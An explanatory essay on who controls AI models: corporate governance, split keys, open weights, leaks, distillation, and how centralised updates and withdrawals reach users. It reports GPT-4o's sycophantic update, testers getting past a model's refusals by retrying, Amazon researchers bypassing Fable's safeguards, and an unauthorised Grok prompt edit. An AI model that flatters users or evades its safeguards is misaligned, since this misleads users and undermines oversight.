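Class F is a single share, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. Someone who bought every Class A share on the market would still lose a general vote to the founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts each co-founder's Class A holding at about 240 million shares. The co-founders' holdings together make up roughly a tenth of the company. If they give away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged, they would own about 2% of the company and still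 hold 50.1% of the votes.

The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so four of the seven are enough. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes, so the public in effect decides. The share expires once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. If exactly three founders remain, two of them could control a majority of the general vote.

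However, the general vote elects only three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four, although one of those seats requires an additional approval. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust was meant to help commit the company to safety while still letting it earn profits for investors. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. Four of the five positions were filled at the time of the offering, one of them by Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve.

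If the trustees also choose directors by majority, three of them could replace most of the board, though one seat requires extra approval. The new directors could then appoint a new chief executive, who could order staff to change or withdraw Claude. The trustees can't give that order themselves, because the S-1 denies them any authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

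A vacant board seat can weaken the trust considerably. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the rules shortly before the offering, when one of the trust's four board seats was vacant and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. If the board had split between the trust's three directors and the other three, Amodei's side would have won. The company also had to warn the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to anyone else, which gave the trust time to object through its directors but no power to veto the copy.

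People outside the trust may also be able to override it. Before the offering, a supermajority of investors could end it, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the new rules as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. He expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it after that. On his reading, the trust's board majority gives it less power than it appears to while the founders and employees are united, but much more if they become divided.

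### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI also places a body with a public mission above a company that earns profits. Under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. OpenAI's formal structure is simpler than Anthropic's because it has no equivalent of the founder share, and whoever has a majority on the foundation's board can change the company's leadership. One critic told Fortune that if the agreement made it difficult to sell shares to the public, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it.

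OpenAI's history also shows that formal authority can fail without the cooperation of staff. In November 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that then controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Dependence on staff would also limit a chief executive who wanted to misuse a model, at least until AI systems can do most of the employees' work.

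Control at Meta is more concentrated. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has super-voting shares. They give him a majority of the votes, and he is also chief executive, so he can replace the directors who supervise him. At Anthropic, doing the same would take an alliance of several founders and trustees. However, Meta has published the weights of many of its models, and nobody can recall those, however many votes they hold.

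### Keys that no one person holds

Two-person approval is the simplest way to split technical control. The system carries out a request only after a second authorised person confirms it. But the requirement is itself software, so an administrator may be able to change it.

A threshold key avoids this problem because nobody has the complete key. In a k-of-n scheme, n people each hold a piece. Any k of them can reconstruct the key, but fewer than k learn nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published such a scheme in 1979, based on the fact that two points determine a straight line.

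Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The system picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line

y = 7 + 4x

The system gives the first holder the point (1, 11), the second (2, 15) and the third (3, 19), then deletes the line. If the first and third holders meet, they can calculate the slope as (19 − 11)/(3 − 1) = 4 and follow the line back to x = 0, where y is the key, 7. One holder alone can't do this, because lines through a single point can cross x = 0 at any value. For a threshold of three, the system uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and higher thresholds use curves that take more points. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that prevents a holder from learning anything about the key from one point.

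Choosing k involves a trade-off between misuse and delay. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of being willing to misuse the key and, separately, a 10% chance of being unavailable when the company needs it:

| Scheme | Chance that enough holders would misuse it | Chance that too few are available | Refusals needed to block its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 2 |
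| 3 of 7 | 0.4% | 0.02% | 5 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 2.6% | 3 |
| 7 of 7 | Almost zero | 52% | 1 |

Requiring three of the seven holders makes the key safer and more dependable than relying on a single holder. Requiring all seven would make misuse almost impossible, but the company would be unable to use the key about half the time, and any one holder could block its use.

The internet has relied on a similar arrangement since 2010. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages a root key that lets computers check whether entries at the top of the internet's address book are genuine. The key is stored in hardware security modules at two sites, in California and Virginia. About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers hold a ceremony at one of the sites and broadcast it online. Each site has seven assigned volunteers, each with a physical key to a deposit box containing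 a smart card. The module works only when at least three of the seven cards are present. It then signs the working keys for roughly the next three months. The volunteers also need the staff, who alone can open the room and the safes.

An AI developer could apply the idea to each of the three actions. Copying the weights to a new site could require three of seven key holders to unlock them. For changes, the developer could set the servers to load only versions signed with the threshold key, much as the draft SL5 standard already requires signed code. For withdrawal, the model's permission to run could expire every three months, as the root key's signatures do, so that five of the seven holders could shut the model down by declining to renew it. This would take much more work for a model than for the root key, because developers release new versions and move weights between machines far more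 often than four times a year.

### Collusion, emergencies and replacement

The low chances of misuse in the table depend on the holders deciding independently. Seven employees who report to the same executive, or whose savings are all in the company's shares, may respond to pressure in the same way. If all the holders always acted alike, the chance of misuse in every scheme would return to 5%. Choosing holders from different employers and countries makes them more independent but harder to assemble.

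Emergencies are another weak point. In April 2020, when the pandemic prevented travel, several of ICANN's volunteers sent the keys to their deposit boxes to staff, who held the ceremony without them. Staff signed enough working keys for nine months instead of three, so that nobody would have to travel again soon. The exception was probably harmless, since the volunteers had agreed to it and could watch online, but staff briefly held everything they needed to perform the ceremony themselves. A company that runs a model around the clock will want a faster override, and whoever can declare an emergency will then hold much of the power that splitting the key was meant to remove. Requiring a second person to confirm the emergency, and reporting each use of the override to the board, would limit this power without slowing the response much.

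Executives may also be able to replace the key-holders. In a three-of-seven scheme, a chief executive who can reassign staff needs only three people willing to cooperate, and can dismiss those who refuse. Fixed terms and key-holders from outside the company make this harder, but someone still has to appoint the outsiders. ICANN selects its own volunteers, and Anthropic's trustees choose their successors.

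A split key protects the weights only while they are encrypted. Once the keyholders approve a model for use, its decrypted weights sit in the memory of thousands of chips, and the main risk comes from the people who manage those machines. Splitting the key therefore has limited value unless the company also restricts what those people can do.

### One model with two levels of access

A developer can restrict who uses a model even when copies aren't scarce. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

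This resembles the newsletter sold in two versions, except that the newsletter's readers chose their own version, whereas Anthropic decides who gets Mythos. Anthropic could supply every applicant that paid for the compute it used, but refuses applicants because of the harm they might do. The knowledge that helps a security team repair a flaw can also help someone exploit it.

If Anthropic gives only one of two competing security companies access to Mythos, that decision may affect which company finds a client's weaknesses first. The company without access can use another developer's model, or an open-weight model if one is good enough. The restriction also works only while Anthropic keeps the weights to itself.

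### Outside audits and reporting rules

Most of these controls are company policy, which the company can change. In September 2026, six companies made voluntary commitments to President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

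State laws are binding but mostly concern disclosure. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. It also protects whistleblowers, which matters because an employee may be the only person who knows that someone has bypassed a control. Developers there have 15 days to report a serious incident. New York will require similar frameworks from January 2027, allow only 72 hours for incident reports, and impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The maximum fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

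Illinois goes furthest, with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor could test whether two-person approval works as the company describes it, how often staff use the emergency override, and who can remove a key-holder. If a single executive can remove one, the auditor can report it but doesn't have a key or a board vote.

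## How models spread beyond their owners' control

Access controls protect a model only while the developer alone holds its weights. The third premise, that owners can keep others from copying a model, also may not hold if the developer publishes the weights, someone steals them, or someone uses the model's outputs to train another model (distillation).

### Publishing the weights

A developer spends almost nothing to publish a model. It uploads the file to a public site, and other people's machines then make and pass on the copies. Its main cost is the income it could have earned as the only host.

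According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. People who download such a model therefore cannot easily repeat its training.

DeepSeek has repeatedly published its main models, including V3 in December 2024, R1 in January 2025, V3.2 in December 2025 and V4-Pro in April 2026. A developer that does this can remove its own uploads or stop publishing new versions, but it cannot delete other people's copies.

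Access to a model's capabilities is also harder to restrict when several developers have similar models. If five developers each independently have a 20% chance of publishing their weights, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Once one does, people can download a model about as good as the other four, even if those developers guard their own weights perfectly.

Developers sometimes change their policy on releasing model weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch AI's database lists its Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. Several of Alibaba's recent Qwen models are also available only as hosted services. Mozilla reports that in the summer of 2026 a major US laboratory returned to releasing open weights, and the US government considered banning such releases but decided against it. A ban would mainly have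 affected future releases and commercial hosts, since nobody knows where all the existing copies are.

### Leaks and theft

The best-known leak involved Meta's first LLaMA model. In February 2023, Meta offered the model's weights to researchers who applied for them. A week after the announcement, the weights were on the message board 4chan, according to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*. They also spread through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file pass pieces of it on to others. Meta appears to have vetted applicants only minimally, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023).

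ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak* gives LLaMA's size as 65 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 130 gigabytes, which takes about three hours to download over a 100-megabit home connection.

In June, US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse. By then nobody could have retrieved the leaked file. Even after the leak, Meta released Llama 2 in July free of charge for research and commercial use, as Vipra and Korinek note.

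The LLaMA case is weak evidence about how easily someone could steal a leading company's best model. Meta had already sent the weights to people outside the company, so whoever posted them presumably didn't have to break in. Copying weights from a few guarded systems is much harder, though a thief who succeeded would pay only for the break-in and not for the training. At the end of 2025, there was still no publicly confirmed case of such a theft.

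A secret theft also spreads control much less than a leak does. Anyone could download LLaMA after it leaked, but a government that stole a model would have little reason to share it. The model would then have two holders, and the owner's customers would depend on the owner as much as before.

### Distillation

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without its weights. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and keeps the good answers. The developer then trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. If the teacher's output includes its reasoning, the student can learn the intermediate steps as well.

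*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on using US models to train Chinese ones. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba's researchers later had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models on it.

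The answers are cheap. Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so the 5,000 answers would cost $500 if each were 5,000 tokens long. Ten billion tokens would cost $200,000. The developer still has to pay for the student model's original training and for the chips that train it on the answers.

A student model does not acquire all of its teacher's abilities, and it may never overtake the teacher through distillation. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation could come to depend on other companies' breakthroughs.

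A provider that discovers a rival distilling its model can close the accounts involved, but it cannot recover the answers the rival has already collected or the model trained on them. It can still make its newer models harder to distill, because a rival that wants their abilities needs new answers from them.

### The accusations against six Chinese companies

In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They allegedly got around regional restrictions through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", and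 saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy, and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek probably paid little for the tokens themselves. If the accusation is right, the larger omission is what American companies spent developing the models that produced the data. The $5.6 million could then be an accurate cost for a company that trains on another model's answers, but only while someone else develops that model and sells access to it.

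Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek had released V3 and R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which came out early enough for DeepSeek to have used them to train the original V3 and R1.

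Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in July, at talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Later that month, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). The ministry called the September accusations groundless, accused Washington of a double standard, and promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The foreign ministry dismissed the claims as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

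Distillation is common and not illegal, but both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. The complaint that companies hid their identities to break their suppliers' terms is harder to dismiss as a double standard than a complaint about distillation itself.

People close to the dispute also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

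Events since American companies strengthened their defences give some support to each side. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but missed that date partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That month it instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs like models three or four times its size. If so, better engineering can make up for some of what the safeguards prevent.

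Access to chips may matter more than either. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects to need a year or longer, instead of six months, between major releases if it loses that computing power entirely.

### How far open-weight models trail

The lag is the time between a hosted model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the day a model's weights became public and looks back to the first day on which a publicly available hosted model had an equal or higher score on the same index of tests:

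| Open-weight model | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, scoring 337 against 368 for the leading hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2. Its lag behind hosted models had grown from 64 days at its release, 29 days earlier, to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so measuring it only at release makes open-weight models look closer to hosted ones than they usually are.

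Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag across every day. From January to late May 2026 the average was four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. The test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up unless the hosted model's lead is statistically significant. If the open-weight model's estimated score has to be higher than the hosted model's, the average for 2026 rises to six months.

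The choice of tests affects the measured lag even more. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. But private tests may slightly exaggerate the lag, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts whose software can make the models perform worse. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest when R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since.

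In cybersecurity, the lag between open-weight models and the frontier seems to have shrunk. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts it at 4 to 7 months for two models released in the spring and early summer of 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI used different tests and found a lag of 6 to 7 months (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The lag has stayed between roughly two and ten months since 2024, and whether it is growing depends on what one measures.

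The gap between hosted and open-weight models may be larger in practical work than on any benchmark. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. No model reliably met its standards. The best hosted models did fairly well on coding and data analysis, but open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

These comparisons all exclude models that companies have not released. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before selling access to it, and an open-weight equivalent appears three months after that, the developer has had a six-month lead over people who rely on downloadable models.

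### When a lead of a few months is enough

A lag that stays constant in months can still leave a growing difference in ability. Using data on how long a task models can complete, Mozilla estimates that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind, and that the length of task the best hosted models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At any moment, then, hosted models can handle tasks about

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

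times as long. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, so a model 4.4 months behind would manage tasks of about 7 hours. If both kept improving at the same rate for a year, they would reach about 54 and 31 hours. The lag would be unchanged, but the difference would have grown from 5 hours to 23.

Whether such a lead gives its holder power depends on what the holder can finish before others catch up. If the lag is 93 days, a company that spends them answering customers' emails slightly better than its competitors gains little that will last. A group with the only model able to break into well-defended networks could gain something lasting. One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. A group could attempt many such attacks in 93 days. Its victims could later download an equally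 good model and use it to repair their systems, but they could not take back the stolen data.

The same delay can help defenders. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best hosted models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download similar models. Only defenders with access to the hosted models benefit, and the models' owners decide who gets access.

### What a copy does not bring

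Someone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it and has to take over much of the provider's work. In a survey of 1,411 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% said the cost of infrastructure or compute was a challenge in using open models, 26% cited security, privacy or compliance, and 24% cited maintenance and updates. Only 17% cited poor model performance. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to be used in a finished product or service, which Mozilla attributes to tools rather than ability. Providers of closed models often include security certifications and terms for handling medical data, which a hospital would otherwise have to arrange itself.

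A copy doesn't include the owner's later improvements and fixes, although some users prefer a model that doesn't change. Once a company has thoroughly tested a copy, it can keep using it for years, whereas a provider might change or retire a hosted model at short notice.

The clearest advantage of open-weight models is their lower price. In AISI's network test, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, but V4-Pro did not get as far through the attack as the others.

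Someone who copies a model does not get its customers either, though some customers are easy to attract. OpenRouter passes software developers' requests to whichever model they choose. In August 2026, eight of its ten most-used models had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. But OpenRouter's users have already arranged their work so that they can switch between models. An office that has given everybody the same assistant, with access to their email and files, would find it much harder to switch.

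### Who controls a published model

People who run a published model on their own machines gain the most control, and some of them could never have rented a model that met their needs. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf to get a diagnosis. The model is small enough to run on the phone, so it works without a signal and no company can withdraw it by switching off a server.

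Most organisations don't own chips suitable for the largest models, so they pay a host to run the models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI handled for outside software developers at the end of March. A host can filter, alter or withdraw the version it runs, much as OpenAI can with its own models, but its customers can move their work to another host with the same weights. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6. Customers who objected could look for another company to run the published models, which they couldn't do if only one provider had the weights.

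The original developer also keeps some influence. It has decided what the model refuses to do, how it answers political questions and which languages it handles best. Users can change these behaviors, but doing so takes data and skill, and most probably leave the model as it is. When the developer publishes a new version, people who use the old one will often find it the easiest upgrade. Moonshot therefore sets the defaults for Kimi's users around the world but cannot impose them, since each user can refuse the next version or modify the current one. If a few developers produce nearly all the popular open-weight models, they will set the defaults even if control over individual copies is widely spread.

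### Misuse and the checks on owners

Open release makes it very hard for one group to deny everyone else a model or change it without their consent. For the same reason, it removes most ways to stop misuse. The host of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. None of this works on copies that strangers run privately. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but AISI warns that people with the weights can often undo this training easily. When V4-Pro refused some of the cybersecurity tasks set by AISI's testers, they got past the refusals without undoing the training, by trying again a few times.

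Senators Hawley and Blumenthal made the same objection in 2023, writing that open models such as LLaMA "will always be available to bad actors" (MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release*). LLaMA was too weak for this to matter much. The objection matters more now that hosted models are much better at breaking into networks and open-weight models catch up within months.

Vipra and Korinek give a reason concentration might make AI safer. Competition can push companies to release products quickly and spend less on safety, whereas a company with most of the market bears more of the cost when something goes wrong. Suppose an accident would cost AI companies $10 billion in lost business, and any one of them could prevent it by spending $2 billion on testing. A company with the whole market would save money by testing. A company with a tenth of the market would lose only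 $1 billion, so it would have no financial reason to pay for the tests.

This argument covers only harm that costs the company money. It doesn't explain why a sole owner would avoid using the model against other people for its own benefit, and dissatisfied customers would have no other supplier. Vipra and Korinek also expect concentration to increase companies' influence over their regulators. If much of the economy relies on one model, a single flaw can cause failures in many places at once.

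How to weigh these dangers depends partly on how capable the model is. Publishing a weak model gives criminals little help, but it also does little to limit the power of a company with a far better one. Publishing the most capable models would limit that power most, but those models are also the most dangerous when misused.

A developer cannot reverse the decision to publish a model, so one compromise is to delay publication until defenders have had time to repair their systems. During the delay, however, the developer alone chooses who may use the model. If it profits from that control, it has a reason to keep judging the model too dangerous to release.

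## How one decision reaches every user

The fourth premise of the argument about control is that anyone who can change the central copy of a model can change it for every user. This applies to hosted models, whose users can rarely refuse a new version and don't always hear about it.

### The path of a change

A provider can change a hosted model by training new weights, rewriting the instructions that precede each conversation, or adjusting the filters around it, and can also switch it off.

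New weights take the longest to reach users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company releases them in ChatGPT. OpenAI first runs automated tests of the new version's skills, has experienced staff chat with it to judge its manner, and tests whether it would help someone with harmful aims. It then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. If the results look good, all users get it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o this way in about a year.

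A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider places before every conversation. The model processes it along with the user's question, so a new prompt needs no training and can take effect as soon as the servers load it. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from Claude's instructions about a political dispute that arose after Claude's training data ended. The passage gives the dates and tells Claude to confirm the events if asked, and to give a fair account without sharing personal opinions. These few sentences set how Claude discusses the dispute with every user.

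Filters are often separate, smaller models, so a provider can make one stricter without changing the main model. Users may then get a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, and they can't reliably tell that a filter caused this unless the provider informs them.

| Change | Example | How soon it reached users | Whether users can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Over two days | Only in the answers, unless the provider announces it |
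| System prompt | Grok, May 2025 | The same day | Only in the answers, unless the provider publishes the prompt |
| Filter | Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | As soon as the model returned | If the provider reports blocked requests |
| Withdrawal | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Within about a day | Immediately |

Some changes also need another company's help. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, it had to ask Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (LBC, 2026). Amazon could hardly have refused, because the government had ordered the withdrawal. But a customer who uses a model through a cloud company depends on two organisations, and either can cut off the service.

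### A change nobody approved and one that passed its tests

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt without permission. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", xAI said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo. Grok began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and users noticed the same day. xAI published its explanation on Thursday night, roughly 40 hours after the change. The company did not name the person responsible, who may have acted alone.

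xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but whoever made this one got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. Even after xAI's explanation, it was hard to say how far the May change had reached. Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was the cause.

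The edit was easy to spot because it was clumsy. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, most users would never have come across it, and the rest might have assumed the answers were Grok's usual views.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o went through the full review, but the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked helpful combined to cause this. One of them used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

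The same preference undermined the A/B test. Users who tried the new version liked it, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and trusted the users' reactions instead. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company knew from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. This was faster than restoring the old version, but it could only reduce the problem, which lay in the model's weights. The company began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about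 24 hours.

### An update that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's security software runs on its customers' own computers, but the company can still change it centrally. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a routine file meant to help the software recognise new kinds of attack. The file was faulty, but a bug in the program that checks such files let it through, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27.

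Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file disabled about 8.5 million machines in that time. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but the disruption was disproportionately large because many of the machines belonged to businesses that run critical services.

Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that hadn't loaded it yet. A crashed computer can't easily receive a correction over the internet, so Microsoft had to publish instructions for repairing machines by hand. It took until 29 July to bring about 99% of the Windows machines running the software back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). A faulty hosted model should be easier to repair because the provider keeps both versions on its own machines, but the provider can't undo what people did on the model's advice.

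### Switching off a service

Musk's company SpaceX also runs Starlink, a satellite internet service that Ukrainian troops used at the front. Three unnamed people told Reuters that he ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage over part of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the autumn of 2022, according to Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. Daily Asian Age (2025), covering the same investigation, reports that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Soldiers noticed immediately, because drones watching Russian forces lost their connection and artillery units struggled to aim.

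According to the anonymous sources, one person gave the order and several carried it out. Any of the engineers could have objected, but the one who received the order reportedly told colleagues, "We have to do this." A rule that requires several people to approve a shutdown helps only if they feel free to refuse.

A supplier can also cut off a single person. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), and he later lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and had never suspended services to the court itself. In February 2026 a Microsoft executive told British MPs that the court had made the decision, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US,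 India and EU* (2026). Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct this evidence because it contained an "inaccuracy", according to Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*.

Khan noticed the loss himself and moved to a Swiss email provider. The committee's members cared less about who had cut off his email than about whether the US government could do the same to Britain. The executive answered that Microsoft would defend its government customers in American courts and that some of its services could run disconnected for a time.

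Microsoft has openly withdrawn services from a government customer. In August 2025, after The Guardian reported on how Israel's defence ministry used Microsoft's technology, the company began a review. It examined its own business records, such as accounts and emails, but not the ministry's data. In September, Microsoft (2025) said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and it disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. A company can therefore restrict a state's use of its systems on its own initiative, though Microsoft took about six weeks to decide.

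### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a letter from the US government ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the order came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

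The order covered foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company objected to recalling a model it had "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Its older models stayed available, but a writer at ServeTheHome who had been making good progress on a programming project with Fable found them much less accurate for it.

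The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, switching off Fable did little to keep that ability from anyone. The government may have had other concerns, but its letter to Anthropic gave no details of them.

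The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal, with an additional filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The dispute therefore changed Fable for all its users.

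### How quickly people noticed

The cases differ more in how long the damage took to repair than in how long it took to notice:

| Case | Who acted | Reach | Who noticed | Time until reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok prompt | One or more unnamed people | People asking Grok questions on X | Users, the same day | Under two days |
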